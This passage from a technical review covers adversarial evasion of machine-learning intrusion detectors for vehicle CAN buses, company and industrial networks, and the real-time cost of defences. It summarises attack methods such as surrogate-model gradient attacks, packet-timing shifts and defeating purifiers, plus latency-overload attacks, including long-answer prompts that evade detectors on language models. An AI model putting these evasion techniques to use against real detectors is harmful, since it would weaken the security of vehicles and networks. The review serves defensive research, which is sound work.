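| Feedback | Rarely any | Little on the road, perhaps plenty on a car they own | Indirect, when the network's settings change |
| What they can change | Their own traffic | The content and timing of messages | Perhaps the stored measurements themselves |
| Time to act | Days or weeks | About 10 milliseconds between messages | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |

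Cars are mass-produced, so an obvious step for a serious attacker is to buy one of the same model as the target. Buying a copy of a company's detector, by contrast, takes some investigation. The purchased car probably contains the same detector as the target, and the attacker can record as much of its traffic as they like.

The xApp has the deepest access. Controllers typically keep measurements from the base stations in a store that several applications share. If the operator's permissions let a malicious xApp write to that store, it can alter measurements before another application reads them. Direct changes to a model's input then become a realistic threat, though they are implausible on a company network.

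### The attacker's deadline

Deadlines limit attackers too. Suppose an attacker forges a CAN bus message that repeats every 10 milliseconds and disguises each copy with a gradient attack of up to 50 steps. If the attack uses all 50, a small embedded processor would have 0.2 milliseconds per step to run a neural network forwards and backwards over the last few dozen messages. A malicious xApp in an Open RAN network has more time, but it must still alter a measurement before the target application reads it, so these attacks may use a universal perturbation computed in advance.

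The attacker also can't see future traffic. A picture is complete before anyone alters it, but bus messages arrive one at a time and partly depend on what the driver does next. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks*, Longari, Noseda and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered messages in order, using only the traffic already sent. Each altered message then stayed in the detector's sliding window and also affected its next decisions.

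The results depended mostly on the type of message. When a message's contents followed a strict pattern, flipping a single bit broke it, so six of the seven detectors caught as many altered attacks as unaltered ones, even if the attacker knew everything about the detectors. When the contents varied more freely, detection fell by up to 50 percentage points.

### What knowledge was worth on a CAN bus

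*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) tests gradient attacks at three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker controls one device on the bus and can either add messages or silence another device and send messages in its place.

Longari and colleagues used two datasets of real vehicle network traffic. ReCAN contains over two hours of city and motorway driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia, and they added five kinds of synthetic attack to messages with 12 identifiers. One attack filled messages with random values, two gradually moved a signal to a false value (either a random target or zero), and two replayed old messages. The Car Hacking dataset contains attacks carried out on a live vehicle, from which they used forged engine-speed and gear messages. These attacks are simpler because they had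 to be safe to perform.

All six detectors read the contents of messages and flag whatever looks abnormal. Two are autoencoders, which compress their input, try to reconstruct it, and flag it as a possible attack if the reconstruction is poor. One processes a single message at a time, and the other, CANdito, processes 40. The other four detectors are recurrent networks of different sizes that predict the next message from the previous 39 and flag it if the prediction is too far off.

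A white-box attacker had the detector itself. A grey-box attacker had the detector's training data but not its design, and used that data to train a surrogate model to attack. A black-box attacker had neither and trained the surrogate on separate traffic, as if from a similar car. The attackers altered the forged messages using three algorithms adapted from image research. Two take repeated small steps, much like PGD. One of these shrinks its steps as it goes, and the other measures them with the ℓ2 norm. The third, DeepFool, estimates where the detector's decision boundary lies and tries to step just across it.

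| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in detection, ReCAN | 60 points | 39 points | 43 points |
| Average fall, DeepFool | 30.9 points | 10.4 points | 10.4 points |
| Average fall, ℓ2 steps | 20.1 points | 5.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Average fall, shrinking steps | 7.8 points | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Average detection rate, CANdito | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Average detection rate, four predictors | 45–49% | 62–64% | 62–64% |
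| Average detection rate, single-message autoencoder | 35% | 52% | 51% |

The averages cover both datasets and are far below the largest falls. They also show that having the detector's training data helped the attacker very little without the detector itself. In their earlier study, Longari and colleagues used "grey-box" for the opposite case, in which the attacker knows the type of model but not the data. That attacker also did about as well as one who knew neither. Partial knowledge of either kind seems to help an attacker much less than a copy of the trained model.

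The 2025 results include an exception. When the attack moved a signal gradually to zero, a black-box surrogate worked much better against a detector of its own type. Messages that DeepFool had altered to fool one of the larger predictors cut that type's detection by 42 points, but cut the other types' by only about 20. The 43-point maximum also came from a matching pair, in which both the surrogate and the target were single-message autoencoders. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector could match its type only by luck.

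The 60-point fall came from using DeepFool on the random-value attack, which cut one predictor's detection rate from 84% to 24%. On average, the most heavily altered signal in each message moved by 76% of its full range. That is a large perturbation, and it did little to hinder the attacker only because the values were already random. The ℓ2 attack is more worrying because it cut the same predictor's detection of a gradual change from 63% to 12% while moving signals by an average of 13% of their range.

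The detectors weren't very good even without an attack. On ReCAN, between 48% and 86% of the messages the predictors flagged were legitimate. A carmaker would be unlikely to install a detector like that, and the study doesn't show how much an attack would weaken a better one.

On the Car Hacking data, the largest drops in detection were much bigger than the headline figures. Every detector caught all the unaltered attacks, but DeepFool cut detection of forged engine-speed messages to 15% for five of the six detectors, even with a black-box surrogate. Against forged gear messages, no black-box attack cut detection by more than 14 percentage points. CANdito missed nothing on this dataset except in one grey-box test, where its detection rate fell to 14%, although according to the paper's text nothing evaded it.

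### When the disguise fails

Some alterations made attacks easier to detect. The single-message autoencoder caught almost none of the replayed messages, because each was identical to one that the car had really sent. Altering the replayed messages made a few of them look odd and raised the autoencoder's detection rate to as much as 7%.

Longari and colleagues report a larger rise for the gradual change to zero. The predictors' detection rates rose by up to 17 points when an autoencoder was the grey-box surrogate. But the average alteration in that test rounds to 0.00, and it would be surprising if changes that small had so large an effect. Part of the rise may come from some difference between the test runs and the baseline.

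Other alterations evaded the detector but made the attack ineffective. In several gradual-change attacks, the algorithm pushed the forged signal back to almost exactly what the genuine control unit would have sent, so the car received more or less normal data. Measured by detection rate, these cases still count as successes for the attacker. Longari and colleagues examined them only by plotting a few examples, so nobody knows what share of the successful evasions would still have affected the car.

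### Messages prepared in advance

Gradient attacks are too slow for the bus, so Longari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could prepare a disguised sequence in advance and wait for a good moment to send it. They took sequences that had completely evaded a predictor, found other points in the ReCAN traffic where at least the ten preceding messages were the same, and checked whether the sequences would evade the detector there too.

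This worked well for two of the 12 identifiers. Their signals change slowly and stay near common values, so the same run of messages recurs often. One sequence had nearly 1,800 possible insertion points. When the match was long, averaging 38 identical messages before the insertion point, sequences succeeded 95% of the time. For the other ten identifiers, many sequences had no match anywhere in the recording, and the few that worked needed more than 37 matching messages on average.

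The predictors use the previous 39 messages, so when 37 or 38 of them match, the detector receives almost the same input as before, and it's hardly surprising that it gives the same answer. The paper concludes that advance preparation is "often possible", which seems too strong for two identifiers in 12. Those two could still be important, because nobody outside the manufacturer knows what they control. The researchers also had no test vehicle, and recorded traffic can't react to a forged message as a moving car would.

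### The case that evasion is impractical

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* questions whether most published attacks are practical, given the obstacles on company networks. It counts an attack as practical only if it works without knowledge of the model, changes packets rather than features, and keeps both the connection and the malicious activity working. The paper reviews work published since 2022 and identifies three approaches that come close to meeting these requirements.

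The simplest attack is to alter traffic blindly. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, which requires no knowledge. But the attacker can't tell whether the padding helps, and it sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect.

An attacker can also try to infer the verdict from side effects. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) used response times, processor load and dropped packets. These vary for many other reasons, and an attacker who can read the processor load of the detector's machine has probably already got deep into the network.

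The third approach is to train a surrogate on traffic collected from infected machines, as Debicha and colleagues (2023) did for botnet traffic. According to the review, their attacker had half of the target's training data, which is a lot to collect by eavesdropping.

Despite its title, the paper accepts that these attacks "could potentially be lethal". Its main criticism, which is fair, is that researchers assume generous conditions for the attacker and then propose expensive defences that real detectors may not need. But it perhaps gives too much weight to the lack of any attack that is sure to work, because an attacker who tries the same trick on a hundred companies can fail at most of them and still gain from the rest.

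### Attacking a model that has since been retrained

The paper's own experiment concerns detectors that learn continuously. Network traffic changes, so operators may retrain a detector regularly, and an attack designed against one version of the model may be used against a later one.

One study trained a neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset divided by day. It gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over its input features, then ran FGSM, PGD and a closely related method. Each day, the models were retrained on a random sample of old and new data that contained no adversarial examples. The newer models were attacked using gradients from the first day's models.

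PGD cut the neural network's detection of malicious records from 100% to 50% on the first day. The network detected 90% when the gradients were one day old and 86% when they were two days old. The support vector machine's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%. The convolutional network still detected 92% of malicious records on the first day, but its precision fell to 55%, so nearly half of its alarms were false. Its precision fell because the researchers also altered the benign records, which an attacker trying to evade detection would have no reason to do.

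Retraining helped, but the neural network still missed about one malicious record in seven after two days, compared with practically none before the attack. The other results are harder to interpret. The support vector machine's scores all returned exactly to their original values, which is surprising because the model was linear and its new training data included the old. Its weights should therefore have stayed fairly similar, and some of the attack should have carried over. The experiment also covers only two rounds of retraining on artificial traffic, and the attacker never updates their own copy of the model.

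According to the paper, retraining would probably not stop blind alterations, which don't depend on gradients, and an update can sometimes make a model misclassify inputs it used to get right. Retraining also might not stop an attacker who changes one setting in a password-guessing tool, because the model can learn from that traffic only if somebody notices the missed attack and labels it.

### Evasion by timing alone

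*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes how to attack detectors for industrial networks without access to the model or its outputs. These detectors often divide traffic into fixed time windows and compute statistics for each one. The attacker changes only the timing of their own packets.

Suppose the windows are two seconds long and an attacker's packets arrive at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.95 seconds. The detector records three packets with an average gap of 0.875 seconds. If the attacker sends the last packet 0.1 seconds later, it falls into the next window. The first window then has two packets with a gap of 0.7 seconds, although the attack has barely changed. The study calls this false picture a phantom state. The attacker keeps every shift within both the connection's normal timing variation and an overall cap of between 0.1 and 1 second.

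The researchers tested 14 kinds of attack from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, against three types of model. The table shows some of the results at the 1-second cap, measured as the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection.

| Attack | Random forest | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
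| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| DataSense, malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

On ToN-IoT, the attack had almost no effect on the detection of denial of service (including the distributed kind), scanning or password guessing. Packets moved between windows in these cases too, but the statistics didn't change enough to alter the detector's decision. The very high figures for DataSense come from slow attacks that hold connections open with occasional packets. Moving one packet can then empty a window, which leaves no record for the detector to classify. The table counts these windows as escapes, so it overstates how often the models made a mistake, although the defender still gets no alarm for them.

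This is good evidence that an attacker can sometimes evade a detector while knowing very little about it. The attacker must guess the window length, but common tools use only a few standard lengths. A comparison attack that could query the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries per window. The main weakness is that the researchers shifted timestamps in recorded traffic without resending the packets, so they didn't test how the target machine would respond to the new timing. The method is also better suited to slow attacks. A half-second delay hardly matters to someone slowly exhausting a server's connections, but it would ruin an attack on a CAN message that repeats every 10 milliseconds.

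### Which attacker to assume

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) brought together people from industry and universities. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, and argued that attackers rely on simpler methods that work. The password-guessing experiments fit this view, since changing one setting defeated most of the detectors. However, failing to find such attackers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because victims may never report an attack that evades detection.

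Others argue that defenders should assume an attacker knows everything except secret keys. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, because designs leak and a leaked design is hard to replace. The rule is also useful for testing defences. If a defence survives an experiment only because the attacker lacked information, its score is little evidence of how it will perform once someone obtains that information.

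Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A company deciding how to spend its security budget should probably start with attacks that use blind changes, different tools or altered timing, because these take almost no effort. A researcher comparing two defences should give the attacker full knowledge of the model, but still require them to produce real traffic and meet the system's deadline.

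The case for assuming an informed attacker is stronger for cars than for company networks. An attacker can buy a car and take it apart, and thousands of identical vehicles with the same detector may stay on the road for 15 years. A company can keep its detector on a guarded machine and retrain it every night.

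## Deadlines and the cost of defences that run on each input

A carmaker can spend weeks training a robust model before a car leaves the factory, but the model then has well under a millisecond to classify each message on a busy vehicle bus. Unlike adversarial training, defences based on transformation, purification, detection and voting add computation to every input. A defence that performs well on stored photographs may therefore finish too late in a car.

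### The timing and throughput conditions

A system with a deadline D meets it only if, in the worst case,

t_collect + t_features + k · t_model + t_defence + t_action ≤ D.

Here t_collect is the time to gather the packets or messages that the model evaluates together, and t_features is the time to compute statistics from them. The model runs k times, t_defence is the time for anything else the defence does, and t_action is the time to act on the answer, for example by dropping a packet. An undefended model has k = 1 and t_defence = 0.

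The system must also keep up with its inputs. If λ inputs arrive each second and each takes s seconds to process, λ · s must stay below 1, or a queue builds up and the answers come later and later. A system can meet the timing condition for a single input and still fail this throughput condition.

A defence's average running time is a poor guide to whether it will meet its deadlines. A detector that averages 0.1 milliseconds per message but takes 30 milliseconds once in a thousand messages would miss a 10-millisecond deadline about four times a second on a bus carrying 4,000 messages a second. Many messages queued behind each slow one would also be late. Worst-case delays are hard to calculate even for the bus itself. A 1994 method for calculating the longest possible delay of a CAN message spread through the car industry, but *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis,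 Burns and colleagues, 2007) showed that messages that passed this check could still miss their deadlines.

Engineers call a system's deadline hard if a late answer is dangerous, firm if it is useless, and soft if it is only less useful. In their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues recommend reporting slack (the time left before the deadline when the answer arrives), the share of missed deadlines, and the longest run of misses. The longest run matters because a controller may cope with one late answer but not with ten in a row.

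The deadline also depends on where the detector is placed. An inline detector holds each input until it has classified it, so it delays genuine traffic as well as attacks. A passive monitor reads a copy and delays nothing, but the input has already reached its destination by the time the monitor raises an alarm. On a CAN bus, every control unit receives each message directly, so a detector can block a message only if it is inside the receiving unit.

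Processing many inputs together, or batching, raises throughput because the processor loads the model once per batch and can work on the inputs in parallel. But the first input in a batch has to wait for the last one to arrive, so batching can satisfy the throughput condition and still produce answers after the deadline.

### One model pass and twenty on a CAN bus

A standard CAN message with eight data bytes has 111 bits, including the short gap that follows it. After five identical bits in a row, the sender inserts an opposite bit to keep the receivers synchronised, which adds up to 24 bits. At 500 kilobits per second each bit lasts 2 microseconds, so the message occupies the bus for 0.222 to 0.270 milliseconds. A full bus carries about 3,700 to 4,500 such messages a second.

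*Exploring Highly Quantised Neural Networks for Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN* (2024) describes a small neural network that takes 0.11 milliseconds per message. On a full bus, the network would be busy 41% to 50% of the time, which leaves a reasonable margin.

If a defence runs the same network 20 times on each message and takes a vote, each answer takes 2.2 milliseconds. That is well within a 10-millisecond deadline for a single message, but eight to ten new messages arrive in those 2.2 milliseconds. After one second of the shortest messages, the detector has processed about 455 of 4,505, and the remaining 4,050 would take almost nine more seconds. The detector could keep up with 20 passes per message only if the bus were less than about 10% to 12% full.

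A full bus is the right case to design for because an attacker can flood one, even though most buses are not completely full. To run 20 passes one after another in that case, each would have to take no more than 11 microseconds. Running twenty copies of the network in parallel would also meet the deadline, but it would need twenty times the hardware. Randomized smoothing usually needs far more than 20 passes.

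### How fast real-time CAN detectors are

*SecCAN* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2025) presents the fastest design here, which places the detector inside the CAN controller, the circuit that receives messages for a control unit. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The detector starts when the last data byte arrives and works while the controller checks the message for transmission errors. At 1 megabit per second, those checks leave the detector 37.4 microseconds, and it needs 36.5. The detector attaches its result to the message before the control unit reads it, so the unit can reject a forged command immediately.

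SecCAN has less than a microsecond to spare, so a second pass would not fit at that bus speed. At 500 kilobits per second, the window doubles and two passes would just fit. Khandelwal and Shreejith say the circuit could run at 100 megahertz instead of 16 if it used more energy and hardware. If the number of clock cycles stayed the same, each pass would then take about 6 microseconds, and 12 passes would fit in the window at 500 kilobits per second.

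Adding copies of SecCAN would be harder. Its reported hardware overhead is under 30%, but that is a share of a large chip's logic. SecCAN uses 68,888 logic blocks, compared with 887 for a plain controller. It also uses 60% of the chip's logic-based memory, so a second copy would not fit without changes. SecCAN misclassified only 11 of 150,000 test messages from the Car Hacking dataset, but the tests included no adversarial examples.

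The table compares SecCAN with detectors listed in *Exploring Highly Quantised Neural Networks* and in *Real-Time Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System for Automotive Controller Area Network on FPGAs* (2024). The collection times and the last column are calculated for a full 500-kilobit bus, assuming that blocks of messages don't overlap.

| Detector | Messages per answer | Collection time | Computing time | Keeps up with a full bus |
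|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCAN, FPGA | 1 | 0.22–0.27 ms | 0.037 ms | Yes |
| CQMLP-IDS, FPGA | 1 | 0.22–0.27 ms | 0.11 ms | Yes |
| MTH-IDS, Raspberry Pi 3 | 1 | 0.22–0.27 ms | 0.574 ms | No |
| MLIDS, desktop graphics card | 1 | 0.22–0.27 ms | 275 ms | No |
| QCAE-IDS, FPGA | 100 | 22–27 ms | 0.43 ms | Yes |
| NovelADS, Jetson Nano | 100 | 22–27 ms | 128.7 ms | No |
| GRU, Jetson Xavier NX | 5,000 | 1.1–1.4 s | 890 ms | Yes |

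The GRU in the last row, a recurrent network, takes only 0.18 milliseconds per message, but it processes messages in blocks, so its answer about the first message in a block comes about two seconds after that message was sent. Published latencies often leave out the time spent collecting messages. *A Lightweight FPGA-based IDS-ECU Architecture for Automotive CAN* (2024) gives the example of a detector with a reported latency of 5.89 milliseconds. It processes 64 messages at a time, and collecting them takes another 8.3 milliseconds even at 1 megabit per second.

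*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) cites US guidance that safety warnings should take 10 to 100 milliseconds, and concludes that a detector must process each packet in under 10 milliseconds. This is a sensible limit on delay but far too loose a limit on processing time, because a detector that spent 9 milliseconds on each packet would handle only 111 a second.

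In *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks*, Rajapaksha (2024) ran a combination of models in a real vehicle and detected over 99% of attacks across 23 scenarios, with a delay of 25 milliseconds. If the forged message repeats every 10 milliseconds, two or three copies get through before the alarm, so the system can warn of an attack but can't block the first command.

### Input transformations

Before a picture reaches the classifier, an input transformation discards detail that an attacker might have exploited. JPEG compression removes fine patterns, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, and bit-depth reduction rounds 256 brightness levels to perhaps 16.

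*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) timed several defences against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of a picture. SAC finds the patch with a second network and removes it. DIFFender repairs the picture with a generative model. The paper's own method compares parts of the picture with a database of known patches and asks a large vision-language model for a verdict. The last column shows how many messages would pass on a full 500-kilobit CAN bus while each defence runs, at a quarter of a millisecond per message.

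| Defence | Time per image | Reported accuracy | CAN messages in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.92 s | 49.25% | 3,700 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.97 s | 55.25% | 3,900 |
| SAC | 1.58 s | 68.00% | 6,300 |
| Database and vision-language model | 1.97–2.25 s | 79–98% | 7,900–9,000 |
| DIFFender | 7.98 s | 70.90% | 32,000 |

The accuracies are hard to compare because they seem to come from different patch sizes and, for DIFFender, a different set of photographs. The times are also probably higher than they need to be. Compressing a small picture normally takes a few milliseconds, so most of the 0.92 seconds must have been spent on something else. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 0.4 milliseconds per image for a defence based on learned filters. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a neural compression method added 1.5 seconds to the 0.5 seconds the classifier took to process 100 images,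 quadrupling the total time.

Transformations can therefore be fast enough, but they have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Rounding and compression block the attacker's gradient calculation. The standard way around this is to run the model forwards with the real transformation and compute gradients with a smooth approximation. If the transformation is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *GateDrain* and defeated all 12 transformations they attacked, including JPEG, median filtering, bit-depth reduction and random resizing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested software agents that read web pages as images. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, and with added noise from 39.6% to 12.1%.

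Transforming a flow record takes almost no time, since rounding eighty numbers takes microseconds at most. But the columns of a flow record have no spatial order, so JPEG compression and median filters have no real equivalent. Rounding also does little against real changes to traffic. If a defender rounds packet sizes to the nearest 100 bytes, an attacker can add 100 bytes of padding. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews a defence that combined this kind of simplification with noisy training data, and describes its results as inconsistent across datasets and classifiers.

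### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purifier, adds enough random noise to an input to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

Each denoising step runs a large network, so running time grows with the number of steps. *NADD* (2026) reports 0.5 seconds for 10 steps on a CIFAR-10 image and 10.2 seconds for 200. *DRIFT* reports that DiffPure takes 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph, depending on how much noise it adds. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) measured 0.005 seconds for an adversarially trained classifier and 5.11 seconds for diffusion purification, about a thousand times as long.

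The extra time adds little robustness on some tests. *Keep It Real* lists a diffusion defence that takes over 36 seconds per image and gets 42.15% right under a 10-step PGD attack. An adversarially trained model, which adds no time per image, gets 33.20%.

*DBLP* (2025) speeds this up by training a model to do the work of many steps in a few, and describes the resulting 0.2 seconds per image as real-time. That might suit a photo service or the slowest loops of a mobile network controller, but a CAN bus can carry about 800 messages in that time. Faster sampling can also weaken the defence. For video, *VideoPure* (2025) found that a faster sampling method cut DiffPure's time from 37.8 to 3.0 seconds but also lowered its average defence score from 70.6% to 49.8%. VideoPure's own method scored 82.3% in 8.5 seconds.

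Adaptive attackers have broken the standard diffusion purifiers. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), they compute gradients back through the entire denoising chain, one segment at a time to fit in memory. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025), makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural image content, so the denoiser leaves them in place. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TARO's own purifier held up much better, though the test used only 64 images because the attack is slow.

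A purifier for flow records could be much smaller than one for photographs, so the image timings overstate how long it would take to run. The harder problem is deciding what a clean record looks like. A purified picture of a cat should still show a cat, but a record of disguised password guessing already resembles ordinary traffic, and a purifier that moves it towards the most typical nearby record may remove the last trace of the attack. The purifier must also keep the totals, means and flags consistent with one another. If it has learned these rules only approximately, it could turn genuine traffic into impossible records.

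### Separate detectors

In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani built a separate test for adversarial examples to protect CAN detectors made of 254 decision trees. Each tree sends a message through yes-or-no questions to an endpoint called a leaf, so every message produces a list of 254 leaves. Adversarial examples tend to produce unusual combinations of leaves.

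An older method, OC-Score, compares each new list with every list from correctly classified training messages. The comparison took 6.3 milliseconds on one dataset and 31.5 on another. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's system, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder that flags lists it reconstructs badly. Maverick took 74 and 56 microseconds on average, within the 112 microseconds that an average message lasts at 1 megabit per second. It also detected almost every adversarial example.

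They measured these times on a laptop with an Intel Core i7, which is much faster than most processors in cars. On one dataset, Maverick also flagged about 0.1% of untampered messages. At the message rate they assume, that would mean around nine false alarms a second on a full bus.

A bigger weakness is that the attacks targeted only the decision trees. Someone who knew about Maverick could search for a message that fools the trees and produces a common combination of leaves. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani consider an attack on the autoencoder unlikely, because it would require administrator access. That may be optimistic if the attacker owns a car of the same model.

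### Ensembles and randomised responses

An ensemble runs several models and combines their answers, usually by majority vote. If the models run one after another, their times add up. If they run in parallel, the ensemble takes as long as the slowest model, but the hardware costs more. Rajapaksha's 25-millisecond system is an ensemble with separate models for the order of message identifiers and for their contents.

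Ensembles suit feature vectors well because decision trees and small networks need little compute and make different mistakes. An ensemble helps most against an attacker who must rely on a surrogate model. Longari and colleagues found that attacks built on a surrogate may work much less well against other types of detector. But an attacker who knows all the members can attack their combined score. Ennaji and colleagues review an intrusion detector that takes a vote among three kinds of neural network, and doubt that it would withstand attacks it was not designed for.

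Randomising a system's responses makes its behaviour unpredictable, so an attacker learns less by probing it. Ennaji and colleagues' own defence monitors processor load and response times for sudden shifts that might indicate probing. It then finds the traffic features that have moved furthest from their normal values and adds random noise to them before classification. The noise on feature i is at most ε_base + α · δ_i, where ε_base is a minimum level, δ_i measures how far the feature has moved, and α sets how much this limit grows with δ_i.

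This added only 3% to 6% to the running time in two tests, and no measurable time in a third. The noise may well confuse attackers, but it also seems to make the detector miss more attacks. Against silent probing, the share of attacks detected fell from 18% to 3%. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, which Ennaji and colleagues present as a significant improvement, but 89.1% of the test records were benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been equally accurate. In another test, where the attacker used a surrogate model, the share of attacks detected fell from 95% to 42%.

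### When a defence rejects an input

When a detector flags an input or a smoothed classifier abstains, a fail-open system lets the input through, and a fail-closed system blocks it. The same choice arises when a result is late, because the system must act before it arrives.

Attackers can exploit either policy. If a detector fails open, inputs that it rejects or that make it time out still get through, so an attacker doesn't need to make an input look harmless. If it fails closed, an attacker can shut down a service by causing rejections. Gu and Gao's survey describes Semantic-DoS, an attack on robots in which the attacker plays short phrases that sound like safety warnings. The robots stopped as designed in up to 98.3% of trials.

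Failing closed is often tolerable on a company network because a user can reconnect a minute later. In a vehicle, blocking a genuine brake command could be as dangerous as accepting a forged one. A control unit could instead keep the last accepted value for a few cycles, or switch to a simple rule that limits how fast a value may change. Holding a steering angle for 10 milliseconds is probably harmless, but holding it for a second on a bend is dangerous.

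Passive monitors always fail open, because they don't block inputs. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani designed Maverick to fit AUTOSAR, an industry standard for car software. Under that standard, a detector passes each event through filters to the manufacturer's security centre. A verdict within 74 microseconds doesn't stop a forged command if the response has to come from staff at that centre.

### Attacks on time itself

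A latency attack tries to slow a system down and may leave its answers correct. Many of these attacks target object detectors for self-driving cars. These detectors propose many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes with one another to delete duplicates. This work can grow with the square of the number of boxes. In Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack called Groundswell raises the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

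Boxes increased 188-fold but time less than threefold, because the rest of the system ran at its usual speed. If the attacked stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time T, and the attack slows it by a factor A, the whole system slows by 1 + f(A − 1). It misses its deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose a system takes 20 milliseconds, has a deadline of 50 milliseconds, and spends 6% of its time on the attacked stage. That stage must take more than 26 times as long for the system to miss its deadline. SlowTrack, an attack that fills a car's object tracker with false objects, slowed the tracker 454-fold on average and the whole camera system 28-fold. In simulated driving, the car crashed about 95% of the time.

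Other evidence suggests that some of these attacks are fragile. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, tested four attacks that make detectors output many extra boxes. The attacks did not carry over between versions or sizes of the same detector, and each of three defences removed the extra boxes.

Small, fixed networks like the one in SecCAN are largely immune to inputs designed to slow them down, because they perform the same operations on every message. But a defence can reintroduce this weakness if it saves time by running a quick test on every input and purifying only the suspicious ones. If the purifier takes 0.2 seconds per input, as *DBLP* does, an attacker can keep it fully occupied by sending just five suspicious messages a second.

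Gu and colleagues measured this kind of overload in the GateDrain experiments. A small model on a device returns a result in 1.3 milliseconds when its confidence is high, and otherwise sends the image to a cloud model that takes 27.4 milliseconds. They altered the images to lower the small model's confidence, which raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to 99.9% without changing the number of images.

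Waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches its capacity. In the standard queueing model that the paper uses as a reference, the average wait is ρ/[μ(1 − ρ)], where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and ρ is the share of that capacity in use. The devices in the experiment produced 50 requests a second, and the cloud could handle about 36.5. With no attack, 23 requests a second reach the cloud, and the formula gives a wait of 47 milliseconds. If attackers control 40% of the requests, 34 a second reach the cloud, and the wait for all users, including honest ones, is about seven times as long, at about 340 milliseconds.

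Engineers often estimate worst-case time by running a system on many ordinary inputs and adding a margin to the slowest result. Gu and Gao warn in their survey that this estimate is unsafe when an attacker can influence how much work an input causes. The longest running time caused by any attack found so far isn't a safe limit either, since a better attack may cause a longer one.

### Limiting the work a system accepts

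A cap limits how much work a stage may do on any input, malicious or not. An attacker therefore can't get around it by making an input look harmless, as they can with a detector. In one language-model study in the survey, over 98% of prompts designed to cause very long answers evaded each of the three kinds of detector tested.

To reduce the time a detector spends comparing boxes, a cap on their number has to apply before the comparison. Monteuuis and colleagues found that lowering the maximum number of objects a detector reports from 300 to 10 cut its output under attack to 6 to 8 boxes, close to normal. But the detector applies this limit after comparing all the boxes, so it helps only the later stages. A limit of 10 would also discard real cars and pedestrians on a crowded street.

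TrackShield caps the number of objects that enter the object tracker. It sets the caps high enough to admit every object in 99% of normal cases, and further rules remove objects that are probably false. Under the SlowTrack attack, TrackShield cut tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. The defence took about a millisecond per frame to run. It did not restore tracking accuracy, and nobody tested it against an attack redesigned to get around it. In a test with a different tracker, a step that runs before the caps still took 10.85 seconds, so they hardly helped.

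Bounded Escalation, the defence in the GateDrain study, limits how many requests each user can send to the cloud and answers the rest with the small model. An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-user limit, so Gu and colleagues also tested a single limit shared by all users who were not logged in. This cut the slowest 1% of honest users' waits from at least 1.7 seconds to at least 85 milliseconds. But the share of legitimate cloud requests refused for users who were not logged in rose from 2.8% to 52.1%, and estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

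The survey found no defence shown to limit the workload an attacker can impose across a whole system. An attacker can stay just under the cap at every stage and still make the total time too long. For a car or a factory, the designer would have to add up the maximum time each cap allows, include the time needed to collect data and act on the result, and check that the total meets the deadline.

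## Adversarial training and feature selection on network data

Adversarial training avoids most of these timing problems because all of its extra work happens before deployment. In the deadline condition, k stays at 1 and t_defence at 0, and t_model doesn't change if the model stays the same size. But training has to simulate an attacker, and the standard simulation was designed for images.

### The min-max objective

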